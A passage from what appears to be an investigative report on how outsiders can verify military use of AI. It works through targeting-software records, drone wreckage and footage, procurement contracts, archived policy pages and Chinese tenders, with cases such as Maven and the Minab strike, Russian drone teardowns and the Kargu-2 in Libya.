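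Another approach is to compare many strikes. Shabibi compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. His article's title refers to increased harm, but its subtitle says only that there is no evidence AI reduced it, which is easier to defend. If commanders also struck more often or under looser rules after that date, the comparison would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of the software. Even a perfect comparison would give only an average and could not identify which strikes would have gone differently without Maven.

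### Whether anyone records AI use for each strike

All of these comparisons assume that someone knows which strikes involved AI, but a strike in Iraq in February 2024 casts doubt on that. US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that computer vision had helped find targets. One missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence.

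A CENTCOM spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) treats this as an admission that the military can't tell which strikes relied on AI.

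The second statement is narrower than that. It may mean only that the spokesperson could not connect a remark to the press with a particular strike, and the targeting system may still have kept a log. There are also signs that some records exist. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helps run Maven, puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products. The officials investigating Minab could describe what happened to that site inside Maven, using logs, interviews or both. But Minab was an exceptional case with a general in charge. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's routine assessments of civilian harm and found none that covered the technology used to choose the target.

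If the military really does not record AI use for each strike, its denials lose most of their value as evidence. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that AI helped to select a target, and an official then searches the files and finds no mention of it. If the files would mention AI in 90% of the cases where it played a part, the probability falls from 50% to about 9%. If they would mention it in only 5% of such cases, the probability falls only to about 49%.

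It would also mean the military could not calculate how often AI-assisted strikes harm civilians compared with other strikes, so its records could not support its own claims about precision or its critics' claims about error. Even an operator willing to confess, as OpenAI did over DSEwiki, might be unable to do so.

Proof that AI found the car in al-Qaim would not establish whether a software error caused al-Rawi's death. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq. But al-Rawi was standing a few metres from the car, so the blast would have killed him even if the software had correctly identified the intended target.

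### How software differs from a missile

A Tomahawk design stays the same for years, so fragments from Yemen could help identify one in Iran, but software can change overnight without any visible sign. Maven gained its new checking function after Minab, so an inspector testing it today would have a different product from the one CENTCOM used in February. The inspector would need the old version, the data it held and the settings its users had chosen to reconstruct the decision.

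Ownership is also weaker evidence of who used an AI system than of who fired a missile. Only one side in the war had Tomahawks, so identifying the weapon identified the force that used it. But every US service and combatant command can use Maven, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Proof that an organisation has the system does not show which of its many users consulted it about a target, or what they asked.

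Most of the evidence that could verify military AI use is secret. Residents can photograph missile fragments after an air strike, but an AI system's targeting recommendations stay on a classified network. Shabibi notes that even the total number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

Without records, people often point to the pace of a campaign as evidence of AI use. Airwars found that the first days of bombing in Iran hit far more sites than any recent US or Israeli campaign. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had boasted that 20 people using Maven outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A fast campaign is therefore somewhat more likely if planners have AI. But Jones and Kinsella point out that militaries have long used new technology to shorten the kill chain. A large force can also strike quickly from a list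 it drew up years before. People had entered the Minab site in the database years earlier, yet it adds to the count of sites that looks like a sign of AI. The pace of a whole campaign is also almost no evidence of how planners chose any one building.

### Responsibility without proof of AI

Accountability for a strike may depend little on knowing whether AI was used. Outsiders attributed the Minab strike to the United States without knowing anything about Maven, and the main legal finding so far doesn't depend on it either. In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said that the US had neglected its duty to take every practicable step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". An attacker has that duty whether its information comes from a scout, an old database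 or a software recommendation. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

Lawyers could also start their analysis early. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) started from Bellingcat's identification of the missile and considered responsibility for the targeting decision less than four weeks after the attack.

The role of AI matters more in deciding who was at fault, since that depends on what each person knew and had reason to check. An officer might argue that Maven displayed no warning, and a prosecutor might reply that relying on it was itself reckless. A court would need to know what was on the screen and what the officer's training said about trusting it. A standard for relying on such a system may not yet exist. A writer in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, notes that published Australian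 doctrine doesn't say what is expected of a commander who orders a strike on an AI system's recommendation.

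## What weapon wreckage and footage show about onboard AI

The hardware that runs AI inside a weapon sometimes survives impact, so investigators can find it in wreckage, unlike AI that helps officers plan a strike, which stays on their computers. The war in Ukraine has left plenty of wreckage to examine. By early August 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had identified 5,816 foreign-made parts in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components*. Some of those parts are small computers that can run AI.

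During an attack, a drone's computer can hold a lock on a target that an operator has already picked. The software compares each video frame with the one before and steers towards the same patch of the picture, whatever that patch shows. The computer can also recognise a class of object, such as trucks, after training on thousands of images, or choose which object to attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after activation without further human action, so a drone that only holds locks or recognises objects does not qualify.

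Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that until 2026, Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets that an operator had chosen. The developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone say it works this way, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

### Taking a drone apart

Once bomb-disposal staff have made a drone safe, examiners photograph it where it landed and again as they remove each part, because the wiring shows which camera fed which computer. They copy the computer's memory before turning it on, which could overwrite the records of the last flight. They also record a hash value for the copy, as investigators do for a saved web page. They then read the markings on the processors, cameras and radios, look up what each part can do, and study any software they extracted.

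| What examiners find | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A camera and a fast processor | The drone could run image recognition | Whether it did, and for what purpose |
| No radio link and no fibre-optic cable | Nobody steered it in flight | Whether it followed a preset route |
| Stored pictures of terrain | It could navigate by comparing them with the ground below | How it would pick a target |
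| A trained model with a list of object types | It could recognise those objects | Whether recognising one would start an attack |
| Code that picks an object and steers towards it | This type of drone can choose a target | Whether that mode was on |
| A log of the flight | This drone selected this target | Whether the log is complete and genuine |

### The V2U and other weapons with the same computer

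Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published its teardown of the V2U, a Russian attack drone, in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the drone's key feature was its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The drone's entry in the agency's online database of weapon parts reads only "automatic targeting possible", according to SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on Nvidia, Sony, Intel components*.

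The computer in the Russian V2U drone was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the GUR, found only one GPS module in the drone. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, the agency inferred that the Russians had probably given up on satellite navigation because of jamming, and that the drone presumably navigated by computer vision.

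Press accounts of the teardown describe parts, suppliers and performance but no recovered software, so the agency seems to have inferred autonomy from the hardware. That inference is weak because, if the camera and computer were there for navigation, as the agency thought, they would have been on board whether or not the drone chose its targets. The V2U also had a two-way mobile data link, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, and an operator could have used it to watch the video and pick a target.

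Later finds made autonomy more plausible. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that V2Us from late 2025 had no external communications hardware, so nobody could have steered them by radio. But according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, Ukrainian air-defence experts told The New York Times that some V2U tests used AI only in the last stage of an attack. The same type of drone may therefore have flown both with and without a human choosing the target.

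An upgraded Shahed, a long-range attack drone, is just as ambiguous. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that examiners found an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor and an infrared camera, which would allow the drone to select targets automatically. They also found a radio modem, with which Russian operators could control the drone manually from up to 150 kilometres away, according to UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*. According to TechSpot's *Russia field testing new AI drone*, a Ukrainian general nevertheless wrote on LinkedIn that the drone could see, analyse, decide and strike without external commands.

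In August 2026 Ukraine announced that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), said the module "strongly implies AI use in the weapon's operation". A Czech article, Volný's *Ukrajinská rozvědka*, then cited this entry as analysis. The article also mentions a report that Jetson chips are common in Russia's Zala Z20 reconnaissance drone, which is a good reason not to equate the chip with automatic attack.

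Ukraine's Defence Intelligence also has a reason to emphasise AI. In ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026), it presents the discovery as proof that its partners need to tighten sanctions. This motive casts little doubt on the parts it lists, because outsiders can check the photographs it publishes, but it is a reason to be careful with its claims about what the parts did.

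### Tracing the parts

Component markings are better evidence of where a weapon came from than of how it used AI. The Nvidia chip in the missile had a packaging date of March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, so Russia must have obtained it at least three years into the full-scale war.

Date codes also set an earliest possible date for the weapon. Antena 3's *Kyiv Independent* describes a Geran-4 drone that Ukraine shot down over the Kyiv region in August 2026. One of its diodes carried the code 2607, meaning the seventh week of 2026, so the drone can't have been finished before mid-February. Examiners found almost 100 foreign parts in it but could date only 12 from their markings, seven of them to 2026.

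A serial number can lead to a part's first buyer if the manufacturer keeps records and shares them. Journalists sent photographs of the Geran-4 parts to their makers and asked how the parts had reached Russia. STMicroelectronics did not comment on its chip, Vishay did not explain how its diode got there, and CTS did not reply. Nvidia says that it cannot track its modules after selling them. Purchase records can sometimes supply what manufacturers do not, but even a complete record of a chip's route from the factory to the front would not show what software someone had installed on it.

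### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented claim that a drone chose its own target concerns an attack in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing three people. Ukrainian officials and forensic examiners told The New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

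Part of their case is circumstantial. The drones had no antennas, and about six of them flew together without emitting any radio signals. As Antena 3 relays, a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its target, because it could have been following a preset route. The Nvidia chip is not much evidence of target selection here either. The same account says a drone on a preset route would not need one, which is doubtful because the officials also found pictures of terrain on the module. The drone could stay on course by comparing these with live video, which takes computing power.

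The software is better evidence. According to the officials, the module was not encrypted, and examiners could read code showing which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. If they are right, this evidence goes well beyond the published findings on the V2U.

Outsiders have confirmed much less. Reporters saw and photographed hardware from two drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin. Accounts of the investigation mention no similar outside check of the code. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so that drone's link to the ones the reporters saw depends on what the officials said. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, said that if the findings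 hold up, this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians.

There is also some doubt about what the software recognised. Most accounts mention propane tanks, but Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that the computers appeared to have been trained to recognise petrol stations, among other targets. If the software was looking for a petrol station, it may only have been finding the place that people had already chosen, whereas if it was looking for tanks, it chose a target within that place. This difference may be why Meduza's headline calls the drone "fully autonomous" and McAuliffe calls it partly autonomous, although they describe much the same facts. The drone hit a wall before its path could show what it was aiming for.

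The city's defences could help test whether drones look for propane tanks or fly to preset coordinates. Defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around the tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Drones that look for tanks should miss disguised ones more often than undisguised ones, but the sheeting should make no difference to drones that fly to preset coordinates. The comparison would need records of many attacks, including misses, and would have to account for the anti-drone nets defenders have also put up.

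### What targeting video can show

Video from a drone's camera often shows a box around the target. A tracker draws a box around whatever the operator selected, a recognition program draws one around every object it detects, and a program that chooses its own target could draw the same box. A label such as "tank", with a confidence score, is good evidence that the software classified the object, but not that the software decided to attack it.

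Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024) describes a Ukrainian module that can detect and track several targets at once while the operator selects which to engage. Its footage could show boxes around several targets and a drone diving at one, and a viewer could easily miss that a person had chosen that target.

Continued flight after a lost signal is ambiguous evidence too. McAuliffe writes that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone used AI guidance to hit a Russian tank after its communications link failed. A person had selected the tank, and the drone guided only the final approach. If the drone had chosen the tank itself, the last seconds of video might have looked the same. A drone without a signal can also continue towards preset coordinates.

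How the footage reached the ground also matters. If the drone transmitted it live, the radio link was working in at least one direction, which counts against a claim that the drone was cut off but does not show that anyone was sending it commands.

Uncut footage of the operator's screen and controls is much more useful because it can show a person placing a crosshair on a vehicle and confirming the attack. Footage from the ground has a narrower use. If it shows a drone turning late towards a moving vehicle, preset coordinates are unlikely, but a human pilot or a target lock could explain the turn as well as automatic target selection. To show that the drone chose the target, investigators would need to match the video with the software's log and the record of the operator's commands.

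### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people is older and has far less evidence to support it. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, made up of independent investigators, reported on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier. The UN-backed government's forces had driven back troops loyal to the rival commander Khalifa Haftar.

*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces the passage. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2 as one such system and also mentioned other loitering munitions, drones that circle until they attack. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity"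 with their operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked which people. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons were set up to do, but doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 selected a target in any particular attack. The drone has both manual and autonomous modes (KPBS, 2021). The panel wrote that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but did not state outright that autonomous drones had killed anyone.

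Some headlines went further. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* added the possibility that soldiers had been killed, and the full headline included the words "with no human input". Axios also used a dramatic headline, *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), but its article acknowledged that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died in the attack.

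STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But The Independent reported that STM had described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets. Neither statement shows what happened in Libya, because a company may describe a drone as highly autonomous to attract buyers and stress human control when critics object.

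Investigators could have determined whether a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously if they had recovered it from the site with a readable flight log. The log would need to show that the autonomous mode was on, what the software had recognised, and when the operator last sent a command. To establish that the drone killed someone, investigators would also have needed to link it to a victim, for example through fragments, witnesses or medical records. Without the log, radio recordings from the area could have helped, since commands sent during the final approach would have been evidence against autonomy.

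### Testing what manufacturers claim

In June 2026 the head of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a one-time test two years earlier. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that he told New Scientist this at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London. He may have had inside knowledge, but his company sells drones and the event promoted Ukraine's war effort.

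Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the test would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people "if confirmed". Later that August, Tom's Hardware mentioned the killings without that condition. McAuliffe notes that other reports described the drones as pre-programmed, which makes it unclear whether they selected their targets at all.

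Field results can test a manufacturer's claims if someone records every launch. Twenty videos of successful hits do not give a success rate, since the company may have launched 20 drones or 200. The records should include the weather, any jamming, the drone's mode and what the operator did. They should also separate hits on the intended object from hits on something else, because a drone can steer accurately towards the wrong target.

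An independent tester could also check whether a drone can select its own target. Suppose the manufacturer says its drone attacks only trucks. The tester puts one truck among four vehicles of other types, shuffles their positions after the manufacturer has loaded the drone's instructions, and removes the radio link. A drone that hits one of the five at random has a 1 in 5 chance of hitting the truck in each trial, and a (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, chance of hitting it in all of four trials. Passing would show that the drone can select a truck on a test range. Separate trials would be needed to measure its performance among smoke, wreckage and civilian vehicles.

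## What contracts, procurement notices and other public records show

Before an army uses targeting software, officials usually have to ask for money, invite bids and sign a contract. Much of this paperwork is public, and it identifies a buyer, a seller and a date, which wreckage seldom does. But it records plans and purchases, and investigators usually want to know whether and how the software was used.

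### The steps from interest to use

A report that an armed force "has" an AI system can mean any of six things:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Interest: a buyer wants the system or a seller offers it | Budget request, sales presentation, patent | Whether anyone will pay for it |
| Tender: a buyer has invited bids | Tender notice, protest from an excluded bidder | Whether a purchase follows |
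| Award: a buyer has signed a contract | Contract announcement, award database | Whether the seller delivers |
| Delivery: personnel have the system | Acceptance records, user numbers, training notices | Whether they may use it for the task in question |
| Authorisation: officials have approved it for a network or a task | Security certificate, written approval | Whether anyone used it that way |
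| Use in operations: personnel used it on a real mission | Operational log, findings of an official inquiry | Whether it changed the result |

A contract award does not prove that the military uses a product, because the product can fail before it reaches the troops. The US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, with AI to help soldiers interpret their surroundings. The programme had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. A congressman said that year that most soldiers who used the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army still has no effective prototype and has passed the work to another company, Anduril.

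Approval of an AI system does not prove that it is in use. The Pentagon has certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems, so staff there may run them, but the certification does not show what anyone has asked the models to do. Likewise, the lack of an approval is only weak evidence that a system does not exist. A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development, yet the department disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever been required to go through this review. Because the directive allows exemptions, including one for "urgent military need", the lack of reviews does not show that there were no such weapons.

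### Following one purchase

Maven Smart System, the software into which US staff entered the school in Minab, has an unusually full public record. The Pentagon planned to spend more than $103 million in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the joint command software that includes Maven, and it asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026). According to a copy of what appears to be the same article on Puresource News, $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to Maven.

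ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* describes the 2027 request differently, as $2.3 billion over five years for Maven and a related network. DefenseScoop reports plans for more than $1.9 billion in each of the four years after 2027, which would bring the five-year total to at least $2 billion + (4 × $1.9 billion) = $9.6 billion. The two totals may cover different budget lines, or one article may present a one-year figure as a five-year total. An investigator can check the line-item request, which the Pentagon sent to Congress on 21 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

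Either way, the figure for 2027 is only evidence of interest. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reported that in November 2026 Congress had still not passed a 2027 defence budget and the government was running on a stopgap funding bill.

The Department of War's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024) lists a $480 million contract with Palantir. The Army asked for one bid and received one. The entry gives a contract number and an end date in May 2029, but no user or purpose. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the contract would give thousands of people at five combatant commands access to Maven.

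The contract number is the most useful detail in the entry because it leads to the award databases. HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, a page that republishes federal data, shows that an Army office signed the contract and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) funded it. A search for only contracts signed by the CDAO would have missed it. The page also shows that the contract's ceiling, the most the Pentagon can order under it, rose by $795 million in May 2025 to $1.275 billion. Maher (2025) reported the same increase in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* when the Pentagon announced it.

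The amount the government has obligated, or legally committed, is better evidence of what it is buying than the ceiling, which headlines usually give. HigherGov's summary puts this amount at $328.9 million, but the table on the same page lists $292.7 million obligated and $36.2 million in backlog. The summary seems to have added the two, because the page also says the Pentagon has used 23% of the $1,275 million ceiling, which matches the $292.7 million figure. Toh and Ayoub also give $293 million.

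Maven appears in at least two more contracts in Toh and Ayoub's appendix:

| Contract | Obligated ($ million) | Ceiling ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Development of Maven, 2024 | 293 | 1,275 |
| Wider access for the armed services, September 2024 | 71 | 100 |
| Army-wide software agreement that includes Maven licences, July 2025 | 71 | 10,000 |

The ceilings add up to about $11.4 billion and the obligations to $435 million, or 4% of the ceilings. The Army-wide agreement merged 75 contracts and covers far more than Maven, so even the smaller total is too high for Maven alone. The agreement also makes later purchases harder to track. If the Army buys its Maven licences through it from now on, orders under the 2024 contract number could stop while use of the software grows.

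The Maven award record doesn't show what other companies contribute, and nothing in it would lead an investigator to suspect that another developer's model might be involved. The field about plans for sharing work with smaller firms contains the phrase "No Subcontracting Possibilities". But Toh and Ayoub report that Anthropic gives the military access to its model through Palantir's and Amazon's systems.

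There is good evidence that Maven has been delivered. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). This figure does not distinguish someone who selects targets every day from someone who logs in to read a supply report. Statements about particular units are narrower but more informative. For example, the Marine Corps has announced that the I Marine Expeditionary Force used Maven in the exercise Balikatan 25, although this does not show that the unit has used it in operations.

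These steps do not always happen in order. In February 2024, three months before the Pentagon announced the award, the Kentucky National Guard published a description of Maven scanning for "enemy systems", which Thropp (2024) quotes. The 2024 contract followed earlier prototype agreements, so an investigator who used the award to date the system's arrival would date it too late. Similarly, the Pentagon made Maven a programme of record, with dedicated long-term funding, on 9 March 2026, nine days after missiles hit the school in Minab.

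None of these purchase records connects Maven to Minab. That connection comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

### Easier cases and misleading names

Outsiders can follow hardware further than software because they can count it. In March 2024 the Army announced a $178.4 million agreement for ten prototypes of TITAN, a ground station that gives soldiers targeting information from many sensors, according to *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (Nesaw, 2024). By the time the Army ordered another eight, it was operating nine prototypes and using them in exercises, as TechRadar's *Palantir and Anduril awarded a $192 million US Army contract* reports. Investigators can compare the ten ordered with the nine in service, but they can't make the same comparison for a software licence, which one office can buy and thousands of people can use.

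Companies also often publicise their partnerships, so press releases can supply names that award databases lack. Palantir names five partners on TITAN, including Anduril and L3Harris.

A contract with Palantir is weak evidence that a country has Maven, the company's targeting software. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million. Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* adds that defence authorities in Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden already use Palantir software, but not all of them use Maven.

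### Where the trail stops

When a government buys through a reseller, the record may name only the reseller. Toh and Ayoub found that the technology's developer is not consistently disclosed in such purchases. Investigators can sometimes still identify the developer. In *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, Jack Poulson describes using contracting documents to show that NexTech Solutions, a Florida company, had resold Clearview AI's facial recognition software to US special operations forces.

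Consortia, groups of companies that bid together, are another obstacle. The Pentagon buys many prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual contracting rules. Spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and about half of them go to consortia. Some of these arrangements do not disclose every member or how the members divide the money.

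A broad cloud contract may not show which product the government is buying. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle a contract worth up to $9 billion for computing services, and has since awarded about $1 billion of work under it. An order for Microsoft's Azure services could pay for data storage, an OpenAI model or both, and the public entry need not show which.

The Pentagon delays the release of award details by up to 90 days for security reasons, according to OrangeSlices AI's *US awards Army Capability Drop 2 System Software Solution task to Palantir*. The order on that page, for "66 software solutions" at $5.5 million, ran for 60 days, from 16 March to 15 May 2025. An order of that length could begin and end before the public learned of it.

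Records can also disappear from public databases. Toh and Ayoub report that between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon removed contracts for drone and satellite surveillance and for an intelligence-sharing system. Investigators should therefore save a dated copy of every award page.

Classified contracts never enter these databases, and intelligence agencies can classify part or all of their AI spending, so a published figure of zero is hard to interpret. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* shows a request of $0.0 million for fiscal 2025 in a military-intelligence line for the Pentagon's AI office. The office may have wanted no money for that line, or the money may be in another line or a classified budget annex.

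Disputes between companies and agencies occasionally reveal more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) is based on a filing in which Palantir protests the Defense Intelligence Agency's refusal to consider a commercial product for its data analysis system. The filing is good evidence that the agency is planning the work and has excluded such products, but much weaker evidence for Palantir's claim that the agency is wasting public money, since Palantir wants the contract.

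### A sales pitch at Los Angeles Air Force Base

Poulson's main discovery was a set of presentations on the public website of Alethia Labs, a contractor that ran "AI Literacy" courses for the Pentagon's AI office. The company had posted slides, agendas and photographs from several events, and Google had indexed them. Poulson came across the files while searching Google for connections between two companies that analyse corporate records.

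In a presentation from an event at Los Angeles Air Force Base on 17 October 2023, a Microsoft technology specialist listed military and other federal uses for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's version of OpenAI's services. Suggestions on one slide included analysing images and video for surveillance, and using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training "battle management systems", software that helps commanders direct their forces. OpenAI's public policy at the time banned "military and warfare" uses.

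The slides are almost certainly genuine. The Pentagon told Poulson that the online documents came mainly from a course for its purchasing staff, and that search engines could find them because of how the contractor had stored them. Microsoft did not dispute its slide and called the contents "potential use cases". Alethia Labs did not comment but removed the files.

A genuine document can still contain false statements, as other files from the same courses did. One spreadsheet listed Face++, a facial recognition program from a Chinese company under US sanctions, as approved for government use. The files for one course included papers written by language models. One of these papers gave a made-up meaning for the name Maven, and another attributed an American cyber operation to Israel. Someone who checked only where these files came from might have repeated the errors.

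The Microsoft presentation shows that Microsoft wanted to sell DALL-E for battle management, but not that anyone in the audience wanted to buy it or that a unit used it that way. OpenAI said that it had no part in the presentation and had "no evidence" that anyone had used its models for this kind of surveillance. This denial has limited value because OpenAI may not see what Microsoft's customers do with its models. It declined to say when military and intelligence agencies had begun using Azure OpenAI and told Poulson to ask Microsoft.

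Two other clues make some military access more plausible. In June 2023 Microsoft announced that it would sell GPT-4 to government agencies, and Bloomberg confirmed that a Pentagon technical information centre would experiment with OpenAI's products. The specialist who gave the presentation had said on a podcast that Microsoft let federal customers opt out of some of its safeguards. Experiments at an information centre are, however, very different from use in surveillance or battle management.

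### How archived pages date a change of policy

OpenAI did not announce that it had dropped its ban, so investigators relied on old copies of its policy page to date the change. Sam Biddle (2024) reported in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* that the ban had been on the page until 10 January 2024. The pitch therefore came 85 days before the change, which fits Poulson's "roughly three months".

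A web archive saves copies of a page from time to time and records the date and time of each. To date a change in wording, an investigator finds the last copy with the old text and the first with the new. If those copies date from 9 and 11 January, the change happened between them. If the archive saved no copies for six weeks, the investigator can narrow the date only to that period. The archive's timestamps are better evidence than an "updated" date on the page, which the company can set as it likes. Comparing several copies also helps, because a website may show different text in different countries.

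This method shows only when the public wording changed. A company can grant one customer an exception before it changes its general terms, or keep enforcing a rule after deleting it. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, removed its guidelines on responsible AI from its website in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub could not tell whether it still follows them.

The timing also doesn't prove that Microsoft's customers would have broken OpenAI's rules. Poulson describes the slides as pitching violations of the ban, but Azure customers buy from Microsoft, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would explain how the ban applied to those customers. An investigator would need the agreement between the two companies to settle the question.

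### What Chinese tenders, patents and papers prove

In March 2026, Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Euronews that there was no public information suggesting that China had integrated AI into its military in any way (Desmarais, *AI on the battlefield*).

Chinese military units have published thousands of procurement notices relevant to military AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) studied 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from 2020, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging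 Technology published both studies.

One study found 343 Chinese military contracts in one year, and another found about 1,430 a year later. The studies collected and filtered their records differently, so part of this fourfold increase may come from the method. Both also depend on what the Chinese military chose to publish. It probably keeps its most sensitive purchases secret, in which case routine goods are overrepresented in both samples.

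These notices are good evidence that the Chinese military was buying AI products, and some of the products presumably arrived. They do not show how well the products worked or whether units used them on real missions.

Records that name a particular model are rarer. For *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, Reuters (2025) reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found DeepSeek's models in a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year, and Alibaba's Qwen model in one. A tender that mentions DeepSeek shows that a unit wanted a product built on its models, but not that the company took part, because anyone can download them. A unit could also run a model without issuing a tender, so counting tenders may miss much of the use.

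Papers and patents need even more caution. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, described a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot. Its developers, some of whom worked at the Chinese military's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model from Meta using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The paper is strong evidence that military researchers experimented with Llama, but its developers did not say whether ChatBIT was in service or make clear how they had measured its performance. A patent application proves even less, since an inventor can file one without building a working product.

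Verdi and Khlaaf may have meant something narrower. Desmarais reports their remark in a passage about autonomous weapons, and none of these records shows that China has used AI in combat. But China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, so there have been few operations in which such use could have come to light. The lack of evidence of combat use is therefore explained more by China's recent history than by the state of its technology.

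### Measuring data centres from outside

Large AI systems need many specialised chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. Satellite images show when a building goes up and how much cooling equipment stands around it. Building permits can give its floor area and purpose, and permits for generators or gas turbines can give their number and power. Applications to connect to the grid may show how much electricity the owner expects to use.

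Cooling equipment is a useful clue to how much electricity a site's computers can use, because nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. If an image shows 100 cooling units, and each can remove two megawatts of heat according to the manufacturer's data sheet, the site can run at most about 200 megawatts of computers, or less if some units are spares. A similar estimate from power permits would be a fairly independent check.

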